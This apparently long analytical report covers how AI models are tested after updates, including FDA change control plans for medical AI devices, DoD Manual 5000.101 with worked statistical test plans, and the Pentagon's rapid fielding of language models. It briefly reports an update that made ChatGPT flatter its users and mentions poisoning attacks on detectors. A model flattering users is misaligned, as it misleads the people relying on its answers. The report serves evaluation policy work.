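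Changing the amount of reasoning can also affect safety as well as accuracy. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose, but with reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until that share passed three quarters. A developer who tests only the default setting could miss this, so each setting that users can choose needs its own safety test.

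### Customers who get updates without notice

Many companies build products on a language model rented from a provider. OpenAI didn't announce the April 2025 update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it now promises to announce even small updates. Kaplan cites a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

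Where the provider offers it, a customer can ask for a version of the model that stays fixed. This protects against planned updates but not against faults like Anthropic's, which affected requests for the same model as before. Some providers return a "fingerprint" with each answer that identifies the setup that produced it, and without one a customer can't rule out a hidden change. *Scoring What Matters* used these fingerprints to check every call to its main judge.

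Badagi and colleagues advise customers to run their own test prompts at least once a day and to investigate if a score declines by more than 5% in a week. They also recommend testing a new model with the old prompts before changing them, to make the cause of any difference clear. Daily tests are sensible, but their results can be noisy. With 200 independent trials a day and a true score of 90%, chance alone would produce a five-point fall between two given days about one time in twenty, while a real two-point fall would usually stay below the limit. Pooling results from several days reduces this noise.

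Customers can also learn a lot from their own records. Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had begun to do less research before editing code. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, but the two describe similar symptoms. Such records become more valuable when a provider retires a model, often within 12 to 18 months of its general release. After that, a customer can make a paired comparison with the old version only by using saved answers.

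## The US medical device rule for approving model changes in advance

Unlike chatbot providers, companies that sell medical software in the United States often need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they change a model. The FDA treats software that helps diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through its 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

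Under each route, the FDA authorises a particular version of a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) restates the conventional rule that the maker of a 510(k) device needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. Retraining a diagnostic model to find more disease would generally require a new submission, but a new colour scheme wouldn't.

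The rule suits a product that changes every few years, but it discourages frequent retraining. Suppose a company could raise its model's sensitivity by one point by retraining it on last year's scans. The gain may not justify a new submission, so the company waits for a bigger improvement or leaves the model alone. Meanwhile drift can make the unchanged model worse, as apparently happened to Epic's sepsis alarm. A surgeons' society white paper, *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, warns that repeated submissions could delay improvements that would benefit patients.

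### Permission for changes that haven't happened yet

In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. If the agency authorises both, the maker can later make those changes without asking again. Congress gave the idea a legal basis on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 and the current edition in August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that doesn't follow it has to satisfy the law some other way.

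The first part of a plan describes the modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. It also wants to know how often updates will come, whether they will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from more scanner models, and improving results for a subgroup of patients the device already covers.

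The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the maker will carry out each change. It covers where new data will come from and who will label it, which parts of the model retraining may alter, what tests the new version must pass, and how the maker will release it and tell users. It should also specify what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or measured drift.

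The third part assesses benefits and risks. The maker has to consider each change separately and then all of them together, because changes that are harmless on their own can interact badly. For example, if one update makes a model more sensitive and another allows images from noisier scanners, the two together might produce far more false alarms than either would alone.

A maker can't use a plan to change a device's intended use, and the FDA thinks it can rarely judge in advance a change to the conditions or patients a device is for. Its guidance gives the example of software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The maker retrains the model on the same images to detect collapsed lungs as well, which it does just as accurately. This change still needs a new submission because the plan didn't include it. A planned change also needs a new submission if the maker tests it in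 an unplanned way, such as by using a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer). Departing from a plan can make a device illegal to sell.

### An invented example

Suppose a company sells a program that reads CT scans of the head and moves those with suspected bleeding to the top of the radiologist's queue. The authorised version finds 90% of bleeds. The plan allows the company to retrain the same network on new scans from adults, but not to extend the program to children or to tumours.

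An outside group collects a test set of 2,000 scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. Three radiologists agree that 600 of the scans show bleeding. After each test, the group tells the developers only which criteria the new version passed, so the company can use the set again.

| Criterion | Requirement in the plan | Result for the retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Lower 95% confidence limit of at least 88% | Found 552 of 600 bleeds (92%), lower limit 89.6% |
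| Specificity (share of scans without bleeding that it leaves unflagged) | Lower limit of at least 85% | 1,232 of 1,400 (88%), lower limit 86.2% |
| Sensitivity by sex, age band and scanner maker | At least 85% in every group | Lowest in patients under 40, 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Change in sensitivity from the original and from the version in use | Confidence interval rules out a loss of more than 2 points | Gain of 2.0 points, interval 0.3 to 3.7 |

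The new version passes, but the result for younger patients is uncertain because it is based on only 60 bleeds. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 92%. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take nearly 200 bleeds in that group, so a plan that sets minimums by group must also specify how many patients each group needs.

The gain of 2 points is an average too. The new version found 20 bleeds that the old one missed, but it missed 8 that the old one found. A radiologist should look at those 8 before release. If most are small bleeds close to the skull, retraining may have made the model worse at finding that kind of bleed, even though the overall score rose.

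The FDA asks for comparisons with both the original device and the latest version, which matters more with each update. If the plan required only a comparison with the latest version, each update could lose 1.5 percentage points of sensitivity and still pass, given a large enough test. After five updates, sensitivity would have fallen from 90% to 82.5%. The second update would fail a comparison with the original because its sensitivity would be 3 points lower.

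The company runs the new version silently at three hospitals for four weeks, then releases it to a tenth of its customers and finally to the rest. Each result shows the version number, and the instructions give the new accuracy figures. Because radiologists read every scan anyway, the company can find out which bleeds the program missed. If the program misses more than 25 of the first 200 bleeds, the company restores the old version. If the new version finds 92% of bleeds, this rule would cause an unnecessary rollback about 1% of the time. If it finds only 85% in use, the rule would trigger a rollback about 80% of the time.

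The guidance is less demanding about rollback than this example. It lists criteria for returning to an earlier version as a question to consider, "if applicable". It is stricter about failed tests. The maker should record the failure and not release the change. The maker may repeat a test if something outside the plan caused the failure. That is reasonable when, say, someone loaded corrupted files, but repeating a test until it passes would undermine the statistics.

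### A real update under a plan

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, reads chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which IMVARIA staff co-wrote, describes how the company updated it. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the software uses version 1 if any of these is missing.

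The plan required sensitivity significantly above 30%, specificity significantly above 80%, and a drop of no more than 10 percentage points in either. In 300 patients, sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. Version 2 found three more of the 83 patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms among the other 217, differences that could easily be due to chance. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, each version found only 11.8% of cases.

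In practice, the 30% rule was stricter than the permitted loss of 10 points. To show at the usual 5% level that its sensitivity is above 30%, a version must find at least 33 of the 83 patients, one fewer than the 34 that version 1 had found.

The test set is a bigger concern, because it consisted of the same 300 patients on whom IMVARIA had validated version 1. Reusing them makes the comparison between versions more precise, and none of them were in the training data. But as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't provide new evidence of how the device performs elsewhere. They argue that a new clinical study for every revision would be far less efficient, and that improvements could take years to reach patients under the old rules. They are probably right that a new study would be inefficient for a change this small, although patients also gain little from getting such a change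 sooner.

### How common the plans are

Twenty-eight (16.7%) of 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The share may have risen since, because the final guidance did not come out until December 2024.

The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the tests, the required performance and how users will hear about updates, though makers can leave out trade secrets. Hospitals need these details to judge an update, but public summaries often lack basic evidence about the original device. In the same study, 43.5% of summaries reported patients' sex and 15.5% their race or ethnicity. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found clinical performance studies for half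 of devices, and fewer than a third of those studies included sex-specific data. Without sex-specific results, a hospital can't tell whether an update has made the device worse for women, even if overall performance has improved.

### What recalls reveal

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. There were 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

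They also found that 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. But only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year, and many were too new to have had a late recall, which raises the share of early ones. The number of authorised AI devices grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to over 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

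A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between missing evidence and recalls. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. But after adjustment for other factors, devices whose summaries didn't say whether there had been a study had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with one. The 95% interval for that estimate, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference in risk.

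Hardware may explain part of the gap. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment but only 2.1% of standalone programs, and Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this. On the other hand, Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems reported after release. If poor validation causes problems that lead to recalls, that adjustment would hide some of the effect of poor validation.

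Both studies are observational and rely on public summaries, so a maker that did a study but didn't report it looks the same as one that did none. Recalls also don't capture every failure. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that makers hadn't labelled as recalls, and a model that slowly gets worse may never prompt a recall. Neither study compared devices with and without change control plans, so they can't show whether approving changes in advance affects device safety.

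### Does advance approval weaken scrutiny?

The rule removes one check, because the FDA no longer reviews the evidence for a planned change before release. The maker still produces the evidence it would have sent to the agency, but keeps it on file. In return, the maker must commit to pass marks before it sees the results, so it can't pick the most flattering measure afterwards. The protection this gives depends on how strict the pass marks are and whether the test data stay independent.

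The law also keeps unreviewed changes from becoming the basis of comparison for other products. Under the U.S. Code, a company that claims its product is equivalent to a device with a plan must compare the product with the version the FDA authorised, not one changed later under the plan. A changed version can serve as the comparison device, or predicate, only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

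But a plan can't make up for weak evidence about the original device. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the 510(k) route requires equivalence to an older device, not a forward-looking study of clinical benefit, and that the older device may not have had such a study either. An update can therefore pass every comparison with the original and still not help patients. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring studies of new patients, or clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Either would address this problem more directly than tighter rules on updates.

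Model judges, like those that grade chatbots' answers, raise a newer difficulty. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The paper proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update a judge has selected. That seems sensible, since a model selected using a judge's scores may have learned the judge's mistakes. The paper says the feasibility and benefits of its proposals still need testing.

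### Measuring performance in use

When a maker has a change plan, the FDA expects it to monitor its device after each update, but the guidance doesn't require it to publish the results. The FDA asks whether the maker will share monitoring information with users and, if not, why that isn't necessary. A hospital may therefore see only the accuracy figures from before release.

*From Bench to Bedside* describes a 2025 FDA draft guidance that discusses monitoring plans to detect drift. On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. In August 2026 it released a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The FDA (2026) says the paper describes ways to match monitoring to a device's risk. The paper contains 26 questions and sets no rules,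 and Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

The law firm Covington (2026) reads the paper as a sign that the FDA may let makers of generative AI devices do some of their safety work after release instead of before. This could suit systems whose outputs are too varied to test in advance, but it would make weak monitoring much more dangerous.

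The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Publishing raw results could also mislead, because a device used in hospitals with sicker patients could look worse than an inferior one used on easy cases. The results should still be published, but with figures that account for the mix of patients.

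Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The agency has hired ECRI, a patient safety organisation, to develop a surveillance system for AI devices. Yesil (2026) notes in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but has no central way to track how they perform once hospitals start using them.

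## The Pentagon's 2024 manual for testing AI-enabled systems

The US Department of Defense buys the systems it assesses, so it can demand evidence through its contracts and send its own testers to collect more, whereas device makers still run the tests when the FDA authorises a change plan. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, contains the department's main rules for assessing AI-enabled systems. It covers operational testing and live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how effective it is as a weapon.

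The manual is 25 pages long and sets no sample sizes, pass marks or retest intervals. Each programme has to choose its own based on the risk. Programmes must still follow the manual because it is policy. Much of the Pentagon's other advice on testing is guidance, which is generally optional, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as Maven's detectors do. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI "and other advanced types of AI" until procedures for testing them mature. It therefore doesn't cover the agents that flew the X-62A or the language models now in the Maven Smart System. The exclusion is not entirely consistent, because test plans must still account for "hallucinations", the made-up content that generative models produce. The manual also calls for testing all of a system's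 models together, so it is unclear how far it applies to a system that combines an image detector with a language model.

### Four datasets

| Dataset | Who uses it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | To set the model's parameters, never to judge its operational performance |
| Validation | Developers | To check learning and adjust the training settings |
| Test | Developers and testers | To measure the finished model, with both sides using the same data |
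| Independent test | Testers only | To judge operational performance |

The independent test set can't share any examples with the other three sets. It must represent real operations, include faulty inputs, and mix familiar examples with conditions missing from the training data. It may contain artificial images, but the test plan must identify which data are real.

Training and test sets that share no examples may still be too similar. Two photographs of the same truck taken a second apart are different examples, but a model trained on one would probably recognise the other. Testers should therefore also make sure that the two sets come from different places and dates.

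The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data. The manual doesn't say who can do this job, and it doesn't require the agent to be independent of the programme. This is a weakness because the programme manager is under pressure to deliver on time and the agent knows what is in the test. An outside laboratory would be a safer choice than someone on the manager's staff.

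The manual's wording could also cause confusion, because one passage tells testers to share the "test datasets" with developers and another tells them to withhold the "test datasets" for independent testing. The second passage presumably means the independent set, and a contract should say so.

Independent test sets should grow over time to cover more of the operating conditions. Adding data also helps keep a test useful after developers have tested several versions of a model on it. However, the manual lists growth among the things testing "may include", so a programme could keep the same set for years.

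### Getting access through the contract

Programme managers must give testers access to the training data, its documentation and the model's technical specifications. The test organisations help shape the contract so that it also covers the developer's computing environment, the trained model and the settings used in training. Without this access, testers can't check whether the independent test set overlaps with the training data, or tell which conditions are new to the model.

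The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing warns that a supplier may regard its data, especially artificial data it has generated, as valuable intellectual property and refuse to share it. Testing then takes longer and has to cover more. The guidebook suggests that testers estimate the cost and delay of going without each data right, so that the programme manager can compare them with the supplier's price for that right.

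The manual also recommends that contracts cover diagnostic instruments, which record how a model reaches its decisions. Suppose a detector finds trucks mainly by the tracks they leave in mud. It would score well in a muddy test area, but those scores wouldn't reveal that it does badly on a paved road. Instruments add weight and use power, so the maker of a small drone needs to know about them before finishing the design.

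Each programme's test strategy must include model cards and data cards. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how well it performs and its known weaknesses. A data card describes where the data came from and how people collected and labelled them. The cards can help testers decide what to test first. But developers write the cards, so testers should treat the performance figures as claims to check.

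### The model, the system and its users

The manual requires testing the model within the whole system and makes testing it alone optional. That is the right priority, because a model can change when engineers build it into the system. For example, they may compress a detector to fit a drone's small computer, and the compressed version may miss vehicles that the original found. Testing the model alone is still worthwhile because it is cheaper and makes faults easier to trace.

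Testers also have to assess whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it is going wrong and react in time. Suppose a detector finds 90% of vehicles and analysts accept 95% of its correct detections. The commander then learns of only 85.5% of the vehicles, unless the analysts also find some that the detector missed. Testing the model alone would not show how many correct detections the analysts accept or how many missed vehicles they find.

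Live-fire tests must include deliberate attacks on the AI. An enemy might paint a vehicle in a pattern that confuses the detector, or slip misleading images into its training data. Ordinary test images are a poor measure of how well the system would resist either attack.

### After fielding

The programme manager must set the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the system or its surroundings, and must list the measures that testers will need to recheck as sensors, data feeds and threats change. Test plans must also state when, how and how often developers train the model, including any training during a test.

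Testers have to make sure the programme can detect drift promptly. They also support responses to poor performance, such as automatic alerts, a way to disengage the system, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

These requirements are sensible, but they leave the hardest decisions to the programme. A manager could comply by writing a retest trigger so lax that nothing would set it off.

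### What the February 2025 guidebook changes

The guidebook covers the stage before operational testing, when developers can still change the design cheaply. It recommends that testers start work before a formal acquisition programme begins. They can check whether suitable training data exist, identify the components that real operations are most likely to strain, and test those first. They can also influence how the armed forces plan to use the system. For instance, if a detector works well at low altitude but badly at high altitude, flying lower may be easier than retraining it.

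Early involvement also lets testers object to requirements they could never check, and doing so before the contract is signed can save years of argument. The guidebook calls for checking whether a requirement is testable in principle and whether a practical test programme could provide the evidence. A requirement that a detector miss fewer than one vehicle in 1,000, in each of 24 conditions, is testable in principle. But by the formula for a test run without failures, the detector would have to face 2,995 vehicles per condition, or 71,880 in all, without a single miss.

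The guidebook's broadest change is to recommend that programmes build up evidence continuously, from early design through use in the field, and base decisions on the whole record. Conventional programmes go through a series of major test events, each leading to a decision. The continuous approach suits a model that changes every few months, but it creates the same problem as Waymo's pooled mileage unless the record identifies the model version that produced each result.

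Binding policy does not yet reflect this advice. GAO compared the Pentagon's general testing policies with the practices of leading companies, which include bringing in testers early, testing repeatedly and getting regular feedback from users. It found these practices largely missing from the rules for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending. GAO made 13 recommendations, and all were still open in March 2026.

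### A test plan for an invented vehicle detector

Suppose the Army wants a model that detects vehicles in images from a surveillance drone. The drone will fly over desert, forest and towns, in clear weather, rain, fog and snow, with a daylight camera and an infrared one. That makes 24 combinations of terrain, weather and sensor.

The Army expects the detector to find about 90% of vehicles and wants to estimate its recall in each condition to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of vehicles needed is

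*n* = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138.3

Testers therefore need 139 labelled vehicles in each condition, or 3,336 in all. These should be different vehicles photographed on separate occasions, so that the results are independent.

The plan includes as many vehicles in snowy towns as in clear desert, even if the drone will rarely fly over snowy towns. A test set that matched ordinary use would contain too few images of snowy towns to show whether the detector works there. The guidebook similarly says that representative data may even be counterproductive for rare but important events.

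Choosing a pass mark is difficult because a detector that meets the Army's requirement can still fail by chance. If the detector must find at least 85% of the vehicles in every condition, it can miss no more than 20 of the 139 in each. A detector with a true recall of 90% would fail a given condition about 3.7% of the time. Over 24 conditions, it would have a 59% chance of failing at least one, so the Army would probably reject it.

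The plan therefore requires a second sample of 139 vehicles in any condition where the detector falls short, and the detector fails that condition only if it falls short again. This cuts the chance of failing a good detector to about 3% across all 24 conditions. A detector with a true recall of only 80% in one condition would still fail there about 89% of the time.

Precision, the usual check on false alarms, can mislead if the test images contain more vehicles than the drone will usually see. Suppose the detector finds 90% of vehicles and makes five false detections per 100 images. On test images with an average of one vehicle each, its precision is 95%. On a patrol where one image in 50 shows a vehicle, the detector would make 18 correct detections and 50 false ones in 1,000 images, so its precision would be 26%. The plan therefore sets a limit on false alarms per 100 images and includes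 images with no vehicles.

| Part of the plan | What the Army decides |
|---|---|
| Independent test set | An outside laboratory holds 139 vehicles for each condition, plus images without vehicles |
| Model test | Measure recall and false alarms in every condition |
| System test | Analysts work with the detector on the drone's own hardware, with some deliberate errors added |
| Retest triggers | Retraining, a new sensor, a new operating area, or more than 20 misses in a monthly check of 139 vehicles |
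| Reversion | Keep the previous version and its settings ready to use |

For the monthly check, staff search recent images by hand until they have found 139 vehicles, then count how many the detector missed. If the detector's true recall stayed at 90%, chance alone would trigger a retest about once every 27 months. If recall fell to 80%, the chance of a retest in the first month would be 94%. The count leaves out well-hidden vehicles that the staff also miss.

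In the first test, the detector passes in 22 conditions and fails in two. With the infrared camera in foggy towns, it finds 118 of 139 vehicles, one short of the pass mark. With the daylight camera in snowy forest, it finds 97, or 70%. Testers then collect a second sample in each of these two conditions. In the foggy towns, the detector now finds 127 vehicles, so it passes, and its recall across both samples is 88%. In the snowy forest, it finds 100, which confirms the failure.

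If the detector found 90% of vehicles everywhere else, its overall recall would still be 89%. The testers tell the developers which condition failed but don't show them the images. The Army can field the detector in the meantime, as long as crews use the infrared camera over snowy forest.

The Army then adds a second infrared camera with a wider view. Three terrains and four types of weather make 12 new conditions, which need another 1,668 vehicles. Testers can start with four conditions that together cover every terrain and every type of weather, which takes only 556 vehicles. If the detector does badly, the developers can retrain it before anyone pays for the full test. The snow images may have to wait for winter, so under the plan, crews can use the new camera in other weather once it has passed in those conditions.

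The developers retrain the model on snowy forest and on images from the new camera. The testers then rerun all 36 conditions, which takes little work because the images are already labeled. For the daylight camera in snowy forest, the testers collect images of 139 new vehicles, because the earlier failure there guided the retraining. The new version finds 126 of them, or 91%, which is a pass, and it also passes in all the other conditions.

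Comparing the two versions on the same vehicles reveals a new fault. With the daylight camera in clear desert, the old version found 135 of 139 vehicles and the new one finds 121. The new version misses 15 that the old one found, and finds only one that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, the chance of a result this lopsided in at least one of the original 24 conditions would be about 1%. But the new version's recall in this condition is still 87%, comfortably above the pass mark. The Army therefore adds a limit on how much recall a new version can lose in any condition.

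Until the developers fix the fault, desert units could keep the old version while northern units use the new one, but the Army would then have to monitor both. Going back to the old version also has limits, because it was never trained on images from the new camera.

| Stage | Conditions | Labelled vehicles in the independent set |
|---|---|---|
| First plan | 24 | 3,336 |
| Second samples after two low scores | 24 | 3,614 |
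| New camera | 36 | 5,282 |
| New snowy forest sample after retraining | 36 | 5,421 |

Even a well-guarded test set becomes less reliable with reuse. To replace a fifth of the set, the laboratory would have to label about 1,100 new vehicles each year for this one detector. According to GAO, the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

### Does the Pentagon have the people and the rules?

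In 2023, the National Academies committee that described Maven's testing found that the Air Force was at an early stage of adopting modern AI and had no standard, repeatable process for testing it. The committee recommended that the Air Force train its workforce and put a general or senior civilian in charge of improving AI testing. The 2024 manual provides part of the missing process, but not trained testers, computing power or labelled data.

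Lugo and Davis (2026) of Purdue University examined the rules for buying AI-enabled systems in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* They invented a programme to buy a targeting model that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals. They then worked through the planning stage of the Pentagon's software acquisition route, checking whether its policies and guidance specified what the programme's staff should write down and decide. For comparison, they did the same for conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

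They rated the support for the targeting model in five areas:

| Area | Rating | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | Detailed advice exists, mostly in supplementary guidance on AI |
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum standards for recording data sources, label quality or dataset versions |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | Good security rules, but no required record linking each release to its data and model |
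| Updates and monitoring | Partial | No clear thresholds for drift, retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | Strong principles, but no required document or review to enforce them |

The same rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner, which suggests that the gaps are specific to AI. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate AI branch within the software route, with required content for each planning document.

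One researcher assigned all the study's ratings, so nobody can tell how often a second expert would have disagreed. Because the programme was imaginary and the study stopped at the end of planning, the findings cover the documents' instructions to programme staff, not what real programmes do.

The researchers' list of documents also leaves out Manual 5000.101 and its parent, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), but includes a 2020 instruction whose sections on operational testing *DoDI 5000.98* had replaced. The omission matters most for updates and monitoring, because the manual requires retest triggers, drift detection and a way to restore earlier versions. But it sets no thresholds for any of them, so that part of the researchers' criticism still holds. One of the two researchers has direct experience of defence acquisition. If he could overlook the manual, a busy programme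 office could too, which supports their complaint that the rules are scattered over too many documents.

Britain's closest equivalent is the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, published in November 2024. This directive covers dependable AI in general, across a system's whole life, and puts more emphasis on accountability than the American manual does. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and projects with greater ethical risks need higher-level approval. The American manual gives testers more detailed instructions, particularly about datasets. The two would work well together, since a withheld test set is useful mainly when someone has the authority to act on a bad result.

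### The manual's status in late 2026

The manual appears to be still in force in its original form. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, records no change to it in its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries up to 10 July 2026. Reinforcement learning and generative AI therefore remain outside the manual's scope. Later editions of the guidebook were also meant to say more about both, but the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no new edition in entries up to April 2026.

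In March 2026 the Pentagon said it planned to revise its general policies on weapons testing by the end of the year, according to GAO. The Army and Navy expected to update theirs by the end of 2027. No revised version of the AI manual appears to be public.

Policies around the manual have since changed. The manual tells testers to consider the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI and refers them to the department's Responsible AI toolkit. GAO reports that a January 2026 strategy redirected Responsible AI towards models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline testing requirements. The manual relies on the director of operational testing to approve exceptions for programmes that office oversees. In May 2025 the Secretary ordered the office to cut its civilian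 staff.

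## Fielding general-purpose models in the US military within 30 days

Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI until testers have better procedures for it, but the Pentagon isn't waiting for those procedures before using it. In an AI strategy issued on 9 January, the Department of War (2026) directed its Chief Digital and AI Office to put the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. The department plans to offer these general-purpose language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to all three million of its civilian and military staff. A vendor's ability to meet this schedule will be a main criterion in future model purchases.

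The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and security approvals. To remove them, it sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. The board could presumably waive Manual 5000.101, which is department policy, but it can't waive the operational tests that Congress requires before a major weapon goes into mass production.

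In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies. It tells agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". It sets no deadline in days, although Kane and Chaudhry attribute the one-month rule to it. According to Small Wars Journal, the memorandum drops the layers of pre-deployment review that the previous policy required but keeps the language on human accountability.

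Three provisions of the memorandum could help testers. The memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, though these may stay classified. It calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. It also tells agencies to ensure that companies cannot materially change the AI systems the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This last provision would guard against unannounced updates like the one that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

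### The case for speed and the case against it

Officials want to field models quickly because of the harm delay can do. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on the government's top-secret cloud. By then, anyone, including adversaries, could buy several newer models. An approval process that counts the harm from a faulty model, but not the harm from going without a good one, will be too slow. The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, made the same argument about weapons in general. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in a speech quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

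Long tests also work poorly when models change quickly. A year-long test produces results for a model that the vendor has already replaced, while troops keep using an older one that may make more mistakes. The strategy therefore relies on field experiments, in which staff use a model and report problems within days. Hegseth has said that the department now treats barriers in areas such as test and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the strategy but think removing many non-statutory barriers was long overdue.

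Kane and Chaudhry object that fielding models faster than anyone can evaluate them defeats its own purpose. A language model writes fluent recommendations, with precise coordinates and ranked targets, so officers who don't know its weaknesses may trust it too much. Others will see it fail and start working around it, and the military will get little benefit from the newest model. In May the department also raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry say it did not add evaluation staff and facilities to match. If each vendor released a new model every three months, testers would have 32 a year to examine.

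The strategy's measures of success may make this worse. The Chief Digital and AI Office has to track each project's deployment speed, usage and mission impact, and future funding will depend mainly on the last two. Usage is a poor guide to quality, as OpenAI found when its test users liked the flattering version of ChatGPT. Mission impact is a better measure, but somebody still has to work out whether a mission went well because of the model's advice or despite it.

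The 30-day rule does not distinguish between uses, but each side is most convincing about a different kind of use. A month is plenty of time to check a model that will summarise regulations, and mistakes there are easy to correct. In targeting, a mistake can kill people, as at Minab, whatever part AI played in that strike. To show that a model goes seriously wrong in fewer than one targeting task in 1,000, testers need 2,995 tasks without a failure, by the formula for a clean test run. If each task takes a person half an hour to check, one model and one kind of task would require about 1,500 hours, or nine people working full time for the whole month.

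### Agent Network

The department has already announced a system at the riskier end. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a press release of 25 June 2026, describes software that continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options "within seconds". Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, is building the software with Lumbra, a smaller company. The department promises that Agent Network won't select or strike targets by itself, and that it will undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

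The strategy gave Agent Network and six other lead projects until July to give users a first demonstration. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline and had not commented on the projects' status.

Agent Network consists of agents, which are language models that a control program calls repeatedly to work through a task in many steps. An agent usually has tools, such as a database search or a messaging system, and a memory that lasts between sessions. It may also hand parts of the task to other agents. A defence official who doesn't work on Agent Network told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026) that many offices are starting to use agents and some staff can build their own. The official said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

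### Eight assumptions behind conventional tests

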